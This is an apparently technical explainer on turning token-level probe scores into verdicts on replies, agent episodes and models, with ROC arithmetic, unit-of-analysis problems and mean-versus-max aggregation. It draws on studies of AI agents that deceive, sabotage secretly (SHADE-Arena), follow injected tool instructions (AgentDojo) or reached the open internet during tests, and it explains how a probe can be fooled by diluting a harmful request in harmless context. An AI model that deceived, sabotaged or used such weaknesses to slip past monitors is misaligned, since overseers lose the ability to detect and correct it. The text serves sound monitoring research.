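# Aggregating token-level probe scores into verdicts on transcripts and models

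## Probe scores, ROC curves and the steps from token to model

A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes a language model's internal activations as input and outputs a score for some property, such as deception or harmful intent. Probes are attractive for monitoring because the model already computes these activations as it generates text, so running a probe adds almost no computation. Each score applies to a single token, which is a word or part of one. But people want to use these scores to judge larger things, such as a reply before it goes to a user, an hour of an agent's work, or a model's fitness for release. This requires combining thousands of token scores into one yes-or-no verdict, and the method used affects how often that verdict is wrong.

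### Token scores

At every token, each layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, the activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model that turns up in many probe experiments, has 32 layers, and each activation has 4,096 entries. A linear probe takes the activation h at token t from one layer, multiplies it entry by entry with a learned weight vector w, sums the products and adds a constant b:

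z_t = w · h_t + b

For example, if the activation had only three entries, with w = (0.5, −1, 2), h = (1, 0.2, 0.4) and b = −0.6, the score would be z = 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.5. Many probes then apply the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), which turns 0.5 into 0.62 and keeps every score between 0 and 1. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) use a probe of this form, with a normalising step in front, to watch for responses that collapse into endless repetition.

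The weights come from labelled examples. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, compare two ways of getting them. One subtracts the average activation of the honest examples from the average of the deceptive ones and uses the difference as w. The other is logistic regression, which searches for the boundary that best separates the two groups. Their deception examples come in pairs that share the same unfinished sentence, for instance about the reclassification of Pluto. The system prompt before it describes the assistant as honest in one copy and deceptive in the other. Such an example is 56 tokens long, but the probe scores only the 7 in the unfinished sentence, because the system prompt reveals the label.

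Seven scores are easy to look at, but a 300-word reply has about 400 tokens, each with its own score, and the responses that De Negri and colleagues study run to as many as 4,096 tokens. Scoring every token still takes little compute. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model reading the same token.

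### Thresholds, error rates and the ROC curve

Acting on a score requires a threshold, the value above which a unit, such as a token or a response, is flagged. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of positive units that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative units that it flags. Both rates need a stated unit, because a response contains many tokens and an FPR of 1% per token can put false flags in far more than 1% of responses.

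Suppose a probe gives three deceptive responses the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four honest ones 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three deceptive responses and one of the four honest ones, for a TPR of 67% and an FPR of 25%. At 0.8 the FPR drops to zero, but the TPR falls to 33%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every threshold, with FPR on the horizontal axis and TPR on the vertical.

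The area under that curve is the AUC (also written AUROC). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative. The seven responses form twelve pairs of one deceptive and one honest response. The deceptive response scores higher in ten of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score or passing them all through the logistic function doesn't change it. This makes it useful for comparing probes whose scores are on different scales. Bajwa and Poesio choose it for that reason, pointing out that no threshold carries over from one kind of probe to another, or from training-like data to new data. However, the AUC doesn't show how a probe performs at the threshold somebody actually uses.

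An error in published code can make the reported FPR at a threshold badly wrong while leaving the AUC correct. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) re-examines guardrails for AI agents that rely on text similarity. At a threshold of 0.5, one very simple detector flagged 23 of 1,500 negatives and 1,491 of 1,495 positives, giving an FPR of 1.5% and a TPR of 99.7%. The reported FPR for the same detector and threshold was 50%, because the code had interpolated between points on the ROC curve instead of counting flags. Counting changed the FPR in 19 of 21 configurations. Another detector's AUC of 0.998 needed no correction, because the error did not affect how the detector ranked examples.

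### The normal model of scores

An AUC can be converted into error rates by assuming how the scores are distributed. *Lognormal Lorenz and normal receiver operating characteristic curves as mirror images* (Irwin and Hautus, 2015) sets out the most common version of this assumption, which comes from signal detection theory. The scores of negatives follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of positives follow the same distribution shifted upwards by d. The separation, d, is the distance between the two means in standard deviations.

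Write Φ(x) for the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. With the threshold at c,

FPR = 1 − Φ(c) and TPR = 1 − Φ(c − d).

Solving the first equation for c and substituting it into the second gives the entire ROC curve in one line:

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + d)

The AUC follows from its meaning as a ranking probability. Draw one positive and one negative at random. The difference between their scores is again normal, with mean d and variance 1 + 1 = 2, and the positive wins whenever the difference is above zero. So

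AUC = Φ(d/√2).

A probe with an AUC of 0.95, which most readers would call very good, catches 50% of the positives at an FPR of 1%. Φ⁻¹(0.95) is 1.645, and multiplying by √2 gives a d of about 2.33, so the mean of the positives is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean of the negatives. The threshold for a 1% FPR happens to be at the same point, since 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. Half of the positives therefore score above the threshold.

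The same arithmetic for other values:

| AUC | d | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 32% | 13% | 3% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Real scores may not follow two bell curves of equal width. If the positives have mean μ and standard deviation σ instead of 1, the formula becomes AUC = Φ(μ/√(1 + σ²)), as *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* gives it. Two probes with the same AUC can therefore differ widely in TPR at the strict thresholds that matter. At an AUC of 0.95, the TPR at 1% FPR is 75% if the positives spread twice as widely as the negatives, but 16% if they spread half as widely.

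### Why papers report TPR at a low false positive rate

The AUC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0 to 100%, but nobody runs a monitor at most of those rates. The part of the curve up to 1% FPR can add at most 0.01 to the area, so a probe could catch nothing in that range and still have an AUC close to 0.99.

Measured results can differ from the normal model's predictions. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, and reached a mean AUC above 0.91 on data unlike the training set. For an AUC of 0.91, the normal model predicts a TPR of about a third at 1% FPR. Their best probe reached 43%, and the best of the language models they used as monitors reached 55%. Estimating the probe's TPR from its AUC alone would have given a figure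 about ten points too low, which is a good reason to measure the TPR at a fixed FPR and report it with the AUC.

Low false positive rates matter because bad behaviour is usually rare. If one in a thousand of 100,000 agent episodes contains deception, a probe with 50% TPR at 1% FPR finds 50 of the 100 deceptive episodes and raises 999 false alarms, so about 5% of its flags are genuine. Under the normal model, raising the threshold to reach 0.1% FPR leaves 22 genuine flags and about 100 false ones. About 18% of the flags a reviewer sees are then genuine, but the probe misses 78 of the 100 deceptive episodes.

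The acceptable false positive rate (FPR) depends on what a flag triggers. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of the language models they tested could be used alone where a false positive directly affects a user. They argue that a much higher FPR is acceptable where a flag only triggers a closer look, and that at an FPR of 20% to 40% their probes catch enough to serve as a first filter.

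### From token scores to a verdict

The unit of analysis is the item that gets a label and a score and counts once in an error rate. Five units are common. "Transcript" is the general term for the full record of one interaction, whether a single response or a long exchange.

| Unit | What it covers | What someone decides about it |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or piece of a word | Usually nothing; the score is raw material |
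| Turn | One message; for an agent, often one step of reasoning, a tool call and its result | Whether an action should go ahead |
| Response | The model's whole reply to a prompt | Whether the user gets to see it |
| Episode | One agent task from start to finish | Whether a reviewer should read it |
| Model | The trained system, judged over many transcripts | Whether and how to release it |

The probe first produces token scores. An aggregation rule then reduces the scores for one response or episode to a single number. The simplest rules are the mean and the maximum. A threshold converts that number into a flag or no flag. After repeating this over many transcripts, an evaluator uses the resulting flags or scores to draw a conclusion about the model.

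In an audit of 500 episodes with 4,800 tokens each, the probe produces 2.4 million token scores. The aggregation rule reduces these to 500 episode scores, the threshold turns those into 500 yes-or-no answers, and the audit ends with one verdict on the model. An AUC computed on the 2.4 million token scores measures performance only at the token level.

Software makes the decision about a single response, with no time for a person to step in, using a threshold that the developer's engineers picked beforehand. Cunningham and colleagues, at Anthropic, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores the exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a first threshold, a second classifier that needs more compute also scores the exchange, and the system decides based on a weighted combination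 of the two scores. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the full system flagged and refused 0.05%.

Google DeepMind has deployed probes in its Gemini models to catch prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup with two thresholds. It lets through prompts that score below the lower threshold, treats those that score above the upper one as attacks, and uses a language model to classify the rest.

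Stopping a reply also requires the score to arrive in time, which a response-level AUC does not measure. In their study of repetition, De Negri and colleagues tested a rule that checks only whether a response has hit the length limit. The rule had a nearly perfect AUC because every response stuck in a loop runs to the limit, but it fires only when the response has already ended.

When a probe flags an agent, the natural next step is a review. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) scores each episode step by step and compares the scores with a threshold set at 1% FPR. It reports an AUC of 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a collection of tasks in which some agents secretly pursue a second goal. The positives are all steps from the first sabotaging action onwards, and the negatives are all other steps. The AUC is therefore the chance that a sabotaging step outscores an innocent one,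 and does not measure how well the scores separate sabotaging episodes from honest ones.

The reviewer can be a person or a stronger model. After several Claude models had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched its transcripts for further cases in two stages. The first stage used a scan for signs such as public IP addresses, rather than a probe, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude then read those. The search found the four known incidents and nothing else as severe.

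The developer's own staff decide whether to clear a model for release, and they draw on much more than probes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion about the model on a wide range of tests, including some for misalignment. The outcome can be more specific than yes or no. Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, with different levels of safeguards, according to its *System Card* (2026) for the pair.

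Verdicts on models tend to rely on a comparison. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5, it described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of Opus 4.8. An audit by probe also needs a comparison. If the detector flags 12 of the 500 episodes and its FPR is 1%, we would compare those 12 flags with the 5 or so expected from a harmless model. This expected count assumes that the 1% FPR, measured on another model's transcripts, also holds for this one.

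## Which unit is labelled and counted

If the 1% FPR is a rate per episode, a harmless model should produce about 5 false flags in the audit of 500 episodes. If it is a rate per turn and each episode has 16 turns, the model should produce about 80 false flags across 8,000 turns, in as many as 80 different episodes. The 12 flagged episodes therefore look worrying if the rate is per episode, but may be normal if it is per turn. Interpreting an error rate requires knowing its unit and what counts as a positive and a negative.

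### Positives and negatives at each level

Token-level labelling requires marking the exact words that carry the behaviour. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, did this for invented names, dates and citations. A Claude model with web search picked out the entities in each answer and checked them. Every token in an invented entity became a positive, while tokens in genuine entities and all tokens outside any entity became negatives.

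Even labels this fine are wrong for many tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the last two digits are false, but every token gets the positive label. Training therefore starts by fitting every token and gradually shifts to fitting only the highest-scoring token in each entity. For the evaluation, Obeso and colleagues score each entity by its highest-scoring token, so their AUC of 0.87 for a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B is the chance that an invented entity outscores a genuine one.

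The false positive rate (FPR) also depends on which tokens count as negatives. Suppose a probe wrongly flags 5 of the 100 tokens in genuine entities and none of the 900 background tokens around them. Its FPR is 5% if only the entity tokens count as negatives and 0.5% if all 1,000 tokens do, though the false alarms are the same.

At turn level, it is difficult to decide when the behaviour starts and stops. Hollinsworth and colleagues label even a harmless file listing as positive if it comes after the first sabotaging action. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, ties each misleading claim to the turn in which the agent makes it and tracks what the agent could have known. An agent writes its message before its code runs, so the result of code in turn 7 counts as known only from turn 8.

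The single label given to a whole response or episode can conflict with the labels of its parts. In AgentDecept, an episode is deceptive if it contains a misleading claim that the agent has not corrected by the end. If an agent says in turn 5 that it has sent an email, finds out that the sending failed, and admits this in turn 12, the episode is labelled negative even though the claim in turn 5 was misleading. A probe that correctly flagged turn 5 would then be scored as giving a false positive.

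The unit can also be larger than an episode. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tests probes on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent's tools return. The agent attempts each case ten times, and the paper counts cases rather than attempts. A case counts as a false alarm if its highest-scoring safe attempt crosses the threshold, and as a detection if its highest-scoring unsafe attempt does. Of the 82 cases, 75 had a safe attempt and 38 had an unsafe one, so 31 count toward both the false alarm rate and the detection rate. One probe had an AUC of 0.92 over single attempts but detected none of the 38 cases at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5% of cases.

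### When every token inherits its transcript's label

Labelling individual tokens takes a lot of work, so a common shortcut is to give every token its transcript's label. The general problem of learning from labels on bags of items, rather than on the items themselves, is called multiple instance learning. *Label Stability in Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) calls this shortcut SimpleMIL. It copies each bag's label to its items and trains an ordinary classifier on them, even though some of the labels are wrong.

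Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, train deception probes on single tokens, although the labels describe whole responses. At test time, the probe scores the average activation of a response.

Many of the labels that tokens inherit from their transcripts can be wrong. If a deceptive reply has 400 tokens and 20 of them carry the lie, the other 380 are mislabelled. Training can still work, because ordinary tokens appear under both labels and have little effect on what the probe learns, while tokens that carry a lie appear under only one. Training goes wrong if the deceptive transcripts differ from the honest ones in some other way, such as topic, because the 380 ordinary tokens then strongly push the probe towards detecting the topic.

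*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested how much worse classifiers perform when tokens inherit their labels from a longer text. The classifiers were built to filter medical tokens out of training data, not to detect deception. One was trained on labels for individual tokens, and others on labels that Claude Sonnet 4 had given to whole documents or sentences. Tested against the token-level labels, the classifiers trained on inherited labels were only slightly worse. They were also somewhat less effective as filters, and the gap was wider for larger models. The loss may be greater for deception probes, because the share of tokens that belong to a lie in a deceptive reply is probably smaller than the share of medical tokens in a medical document.

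Testing on inherited labels is riskier than training on them. Take the 400-token reply again and imagine a perfect probe. It scores the 20 lying tokens above everything else and the other 380 just like tokens in an honest reply. Compared with honest tokens, the 20 win every time and the 380 win half the time, so

AUC = 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

A perfect lie detector scores barely above chance on this test, while a probe that had only learned to recognise the topic of the deceptive transcripts could get an AUC of 1.

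If we take the highest score in each reply, however, the perfect probe separates deceptive replies from honest ones without error. The survey *Multiple Instance Learning* (2016) notes that a method's accuracy on bags (here, replies) is often a poor guide to its accuracy on items (here, tokens). Where one positive item makes the whole bag positive, a method that finds one labels the bag correctly, even if it mislabels the other items.

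### What a pooled token AUC averages

A pooled token AUC puts the tokens of all transcripts into one heap and computes a single AUC, so the result depends on which positive–negative pairs the heap contains. Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, work this out for data that falls into groups:

AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · AUCᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (Pᵢ · Nⱼ) / (P · N)

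Here Pᵢ is the number of positives in group i, Nⱼ is the number of negatives in group j, and P and N are the totals. AUCᵢⱼ is the chance that a positive from group i scores higher than a negative from group j. Terms with i = j compare items within a group, and the rest compare items across groups.

Their example has six items in two groups. The first group has positives at 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative at 0.4. The second has a positive at 0.6 and negatives at 0.7 and 0.3. Across both groups, the positive scores higher in eight of the nine positive-negative pairs, so the pooled AUC is 0.889. Within the second group, it scores higher in only one of two pairs, so the AUC there is 0.5, which is chance level.

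For probes, the groups are transcripts. Take 50 deceptive and 50 honest replies of 400 tokens each, with 20 lying tokens in every deceptive reply, and assume that we have the true token labels. The pairs then divide up as follows:

| Lying token compared with | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| An ordinary token in the same reply | 1% |
| An ordinary token in another deceptive reply | 48% |
| A token in an honest reply | 51% |

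Only 1% of the comparisons in the pooled AUC directly test whether the probe can find the lie within a reply. A probe that gave every token in a deceptive reply the same high score, and every token in an honest reply the same low one, would win all of the 51% and tie on the rest. Its AUC would be 0.76, even though it can't locate the lies within replies. Another probe might rank the tokens perfectly within each reply but give higher scores overall to replies about medicine than to replies about cooking. It would then lose many of the comparisons between replies, which would lower its pooled AUC.

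When tokens inherit their reply's label, the first two rows of the table no longer apply. Every token in a deceptive reply is labelled positive, so no reply contains both classes, and the pooled AUC is based only on comparisons between deceptive and honest replies.

Pooling also gives long transcripts more weight. *On Classification with Bags, Groups and Sets* (2014) points out that misclassifying a bag with many items hurts accuracy on items more than misclassifying a small one, and Gao makes the same point about pooled AUCs for agents. The effect can be large. Suppose that nine deceptive transcripts have 100 tokens each and a tenth has 4,100, and that the tokens inherit their labels. The long transcript supplies 82% of the positive tokens. If a probe scores all of its tokens above every honest token but does no better than chance on the other nine transcripts, then

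token AUC = 0.82 × 1 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.91

transcript AUC = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55.

The probe has an impressive AUC over tokens and recognises one deceptive transcript out of ten.

One way to check for such effects is to compute the AUC within each group and compare the average with the pooled AUC. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), a study of tissue images, does this for groups of cases with similar diagnoses, weighting each group by its size. As a control, it repeats the calculation with the cases shuffled at random between groups. Groups with only one class are excluded, because they have no positive-negative pairs to compare. For a probe, with transcripts as the groups, this check therefore needs real token labels. If tokens inherit their transcript's label, every transcript has only one class and would be excluded.

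### Deceptive trajectories and neutral turns in AgentDecept

Even a paper that names its units may use different ones for the TPR and the FPR. AgentDecept reports its probes' TPR per trajectory (its word for an episode) and FPR per turn.

The benchmark consists of 477 variants of everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out a mailbox. Each variant puts the agent under some pressure, for example a corrupted file or an order from a superior. Nine models worked through the tasks, taking 16 turns on average. A Gemini model then judged each trajectory three times, checking the agent's claims against what its tools had returned. A verdict needed at least two matching votes.

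Zhang and colleagues replayed finished trajectories through GLM-4.7-Flash, an open-weights model, and trained their probes on its activations, not on those of the agent that wrote the trajectories. They used separate probes for falsification (an explicit false claim), concealment (leaving out a known fact the user should have been told) and equivocation (evasive wording about a known problem). Each probe scores every token the agent wrote, and the highest token score becomes the trajectory's score.

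The test used trajectories from Gemini agents, 37 with falsification and 295 without. The falsification probe reached an AUC of 0.979. The table shows its TPR at three thresholds, next to the result for a detector that flags turns at random:

| FPR per neutral turn | Deceptive trajectories caught | TPR per trajectory | 16-turn trajectories a random detector would flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% | 15% |
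| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% | 28% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% | 56% |

When both rates use the same unit, a random detector's TPR equals its FPR. Here the units differ, and a random detector's TPR is far higher than its FPR because a trajectory of 16 turns gives it 16 chances to raise a flag (the next section has the formula). A TPR of 18.9% at 1% FPR is therefore only slightly better than the random baseline in the last column, although readers used to ordinary ROC figures would take it to be about 19 times better than chance.

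A second detector fires when any of the three probes crosses its threshold. It has an AUC of 0.943 and catches 17.9%, 35.9% and 74.4% of the deceptive trajectories at the same three rates. Its test has 39 positives and 293 negatives, again 332 in total, so two trajectories that are deceptive in some other way seem to count as negatives for the falsification probe.

Someone deciding whether to use the probe would want to know how many honest trajectories it flags, and the paper gives no such figure. We can work out a range. If each of the 295 honest trajectories had 16 neutral turns, an FPR of 5% per turn would mean about 236 false flags. They could pile up in 15 trajectories or be spread over 236, so the FPR per trajectory could be anywhere from 5% to 80%. The reviewers would find all 37 deceptive trajectories, but they might have to read 15 honest ones along the way, or more than 200. (Gemini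 3.1 Pro tended to finish in fewer turns than the other models, which would bring the upper end down.)

If the AUC was computed from the same trajectory scores, it narrows the possible range of false positive rates at the stricter thresholds. The test has 37 × 295 = 10,915 pairs, and an AUC of 0.979 means that the probe ranks about 230 of them the wrong way round. At the 1% setting it misses 30 deceptive trajectories, and any honest trajectory it flags must have outscored all 30, so it can have flagged at most 7 honest trajectories, or 2.4%. That is much better than a random detector, which would flag 15% of honest trajectories as well. At the 2% setting the limit is 14 honest trajectories, or 4.7%. At the 5% setting the probe misses no deceptive trajectories, so this argument gives no limit.

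### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports false alarms for both single tool outputs and whole tasks. Its detectors are separate classifiers, not probes, and they check the text an agent's tools return for planted instructions. The counting is the same as for probes because one flagged output is enough to stop the task.

To get harmless outputs, Liu took the tool calls that solve each AgentDojo task and ran them without any attack and without a language model. This produced 339 outputs from 97 tasks. The same procedure on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, produced 1,533 outputs from 675 tasks. Every flag on these outputs is a false alarm. The table shows four of the fifteen detectors at their default thresholds:

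| Detector | AgentDojo: outputs flagged | AgentDojo: tasks stopped | τ-bench: outputs flagged | τ-bench: tasks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 11.0% | 20.9% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 66.9% | 80.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.8% | 9.3% |

Wolf Defender flags three outputs (0.9%), each from a different task, so the share of tasks it would stop is more than three times the share of outputs it flags. ProtectAI v2 flags 30.1% of the outputs and would stop 69.1% of the tasks. An operator who saw only the 30.1% figure might expect the agent to finish most of its tasks.

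The share of outputs flagged doesn't even rank the detectors correctly. On AgentDojo, Prompt Guard 1 flags more outputs than ProtectAI v2 (108 against 102) but stops fewer tasks (52 against 67). Prompt Guard 1's false alarms must more often fall in the same task, which can only be stopped once. To compare detectors for use in an agent, we need to count the tasks each one stops.

### Lesions and patients

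Radiologists have long dealt with this problem. A scan can show several lesions (spots of abnormal tissue), and detection software can be right about one and wrong about the next. But doctors treat the patient as a whole, so studies report accuracy per lesion, per patient or both.

The FPR is hard to define per lesion. Din, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of cerebral aneurysms using artificial intelligence*, reviewed 43 studies of software that searches brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels. They could calculate specificity (1 minus the FPR) only per patient. A patient without an aneurysm counts as one true negative, but a healthy stretch of vessel has no definite number of true negatives. Many of the studies reported false positives per scan instead, which ranged from 0.13 to 31.8.

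Transcripts have the same problem. Evaluators have no natural way to count the lies that an honest reply doesn't contain. They can count tokens, but the total depends on whether they include boilerplate and background text, as the earlier example with 900 background tokens showed. They can avoid this problem by counting false alarms per episode, as radiologists count them per scan.

Turning lesion-level results into patient-level results requires a rule. *Comparison of Bone Metastases between 18F-NaF PET/CT, 18F-NaF PET, and Planar 99mTc-MDP* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) studied 58 cancer patients, 19 of whom had tumours that had spread to the bone. It counts a patient as a true positive if the scan correctly detected at least one lesion, whatever else the scan got wrong. A patient is a false negative if the scan missed a real lesion and found no others, even if it also flagged a harmless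 spot.

The second half of that rule is stricter than the maximum token score in AgentDecept. AgentDecept counts a deceptive trajectory as caught if any token in it scores above the threshold, even a token from a turn in which the agent told the truth. The radiologists' rule would require a token in the lie itself to score above the threshold.

The first half of the rule can raise the detection rate. The combined PET/CT scan, which adds anatomical images to a map of bone activity, missed 1.5% of the lesions but none of the 19 patients, because each patient had at least one lesion that it found. An agent that lies five times in an episode also gives a probe five chances to detect a lie, so the TPR per episode can be much higher than the TPR per lie.

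In *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, Dendumrongsup, Plumb and colleagues (2014) reviewed 51 imaging studies that reported an AUC. The unit was the patient in 23 studies and the lesion in 11, and they couldn't tell which unit another 6 used. They also warn against treating several segments from one patient as independent, and consider it even worse to take one segment from each healthy patient but many from each sick one. A probe evaluation would make the second mistake if it took every turn from each deceptive episode but only one from each honest episode.

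The AUC can look very different at the two levels. *Application of Radiomics in Melanoma* (Falcone, Verkhovskaia and colleagues, 2025) combined results for models that use scans to predict whether a melanoma will respond to treatment. The AUC was 0.89 in the six studies that counted patients and 0.74 in the four that counted lesions. Pooling all ten gave 0.83, which describes neither group. Falcone and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the unit, but the two figures come from different studies, with different patients and models, so we can't tell how much of the gap the unit explains. Wang and colleagues report specificity at both levels for the same scans, and there the gap is small, with PET without CT at 57.1% per lesion and 53.8% per patient.

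## Taking the mean or the maximum over tokens

The two simplest ways to turn a transcript's token scores into one number are averaging them and keeping only the highest. AgentDecept's probes use the maximum, while Moustafa and colleagues use an average. For the same probe at the same false positive rate, one rule can catch five times as many deceptive transcripts as the other. The better choice depends mainly on how many tokens show the behaviour and how long the transcript is.

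As an idealised example, suppose token scores follow the normal model from the first section with d = 2.33 (a per-token AUC of 0.95). A harmless transcript contains only ordinary tokens, and a deceptive one has k positive tokens among its n. For now, all scores are independent. The threshold is always set so that the rule flags 1% of harmless transcripts.

### How averaging dilutes a signal

In a deceptive transcript, k tokens have an expected score of d and the others have an expected score of 0. The expected mean is therefore the share of positive tokens times the separation:

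(k/n) · d

With 50 positive tokens out of 500, this is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.233. That is a small shift, but averaging also shrinks the noise. The mean of 500 independent scores has a standard deviation of 1/√500, or 0.045, so the deceptive transcripts are 5.2 standard deviations above the harmless ones. In general, the separation between transcripts is

D = (k/n) · d · √n = k · d/√n.

D plays the same role for transcripts as d does for tokens, so the TPR at 1% FPR is Φ(D − 2.33), which here is Φ(2.88), or 99.8%. The same probe detects only half of the positive tokens when applied to each token separately.

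With 5 positive tokens out of 500 instead of 50, D falls to 0.52 and the TPR to 4%. The signal is diluted because the 495 ordinary tokens add only noise to the average.

A longer transcript has a similar effect. If the 50 positive tokens are spread over 5,000 tokens, the shift falls to a tenth of its previous size, but the noise shrinks only by a factor of √10, so D falls to 1.65 and the TPR to 25%. To keep D at its original value, the transcript would need about 158 positive tokens, because k has to grow with the square root of n.

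The threshold for the mean also depends on length. It is 0.104 for transcripts of 500 tokens and 0.033 for transcripts of 5,000. Using 0.104 for the longer transcripts would give almost no false alarms but would miss almost every transcript with 50 positive tokens, because the means of those transcripts centre on 0.023.

McKenzie and colleagues saw something like dilution when they wrote prompts by hand to fool their probe for high-stakes conversations. In one prompt, they asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions for harassing people on the streets. They found that putting a high-stakes request in a harmless context like this could lower the score, even though their probe used learned weights instead of a plain mean.

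Dilution can also weaken training. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) studies detectors for false statements in a model's answers and compares how strongly one positive example pushes on the detector's weights under the mean and under the maximum. If only s of T tokens are informative and the rest contribute nothing, the push is weaker under the mean by a factor on the order of T/s, or about 100 for 5 informative tokens out of 500. The comparison uses the same fixed weights for both rules, and Fujikawa and Sato caution that it doesn't prove that a detector trained with the maximum learns faster overall.

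### Correlated tokens and effective sample size

Neighbouring tokens share nearly all of their context, so their scores tend to rise and fall together. Averaging them therefore removes less noise than it would if the scores were independent.

Suppose each score has variance σ² and every pair of scores has correlation ρ. The variance of the sum then consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

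Var(sum) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²

Dividing by n² gives the variance of the mean:

Var(mean) = (σ²/n) · [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The effective sample size is the number of independent tokens whose mean would be equally noisy:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Even a correlation of 0.01 between token scores reduces 500 tokens to an effective sample size, n_eff, of 83. For 5,000 tokens n_eff is 98, and it can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 100 here. The separation becomes (k/n) · d · √n_eff. For 50 positive tokens out of 500, the correlation lowers the TPR from 99.8% to 42%.

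If every pair of scores has the same correlation, the scores share an offset across the whole transcript, perhaps because of its topic. If scores are correlated only because tokens are close together, the correlation fades with distance. The formula still holds with ρ as the average over all pairs, but this average shrinks as the transcript grows. For example, if neighbouring tokens have a correlation of 0.8, tokens two apart 0.8², tokens three apart 0.8³, and so on, the effective sample size is about n/9. Then 500 tokens count as about 56 independent ones, and 5,000 as about 556. The TPR in this example for 50 positive tokens out of 500 is 28%.

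An evaluator can measure n_eff without knowing how token scores are correlated. For harmless transcripts of the same length, n_eff equals the variance of individual token scores divided by the variance of transcript means. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 1 and the means of 500-token replies have a standard deviation of 0.2, n_eff is 1/0.04, or 25.

### When adding up the scores is optimal

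No rule can beat the mean under certain assumptions. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics, says that the highest possible TPR at any given FPR comes from thresholding the likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the observed scores in a positive transcript divided by their probability in a negative one. If the tokens are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply, so the logarithms add up. For two normal distributions with separation d, the log-likelihood ratio of a token with score z is

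log [e^(−(z − d)²/2) / e^(−z²/2)] = d·z − d²/2.

Summing over the transcript gives d times the sum of the scores, minus a term that depends only on n. Ranking transcripts of equal length by the likelihood ratio is therefore the same as ranking them by their mean score.

This requires independent tokens and two normal distributions of equal width. It also requires every token in a positive transcript to come from the shifted distribution, which is the least realistic assumption for deception. That assumption may roughly hold for a property such as an angry tone, which affects a whole reply, but not for one false sentence in a long report.

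A similar assumption justifies using a linear probe. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that if the activations of both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUC than the best linear one.

The same argument supports adding a probe's raw scores, before the logistic function maps them to values between 0 and 1. The raw score of a logistic-regression probe estimates the log-odds that the token is positive, so adding raw scores approximates adding log-likelihood ratios. Adding the mapped scores does not, because raw scores of 5 and 10 become 0.993 and 0.99995 and contribute almost equally to the sum, even though a score of 10 is much stronger evidence.

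If only some tokens in a positive transcript carry the signal, the best rule changes. Let each token be positive with probability π, independently of the others. Its log-likelihood ratio is then

log [1 − π + π · e^(d·z − d²/2)].

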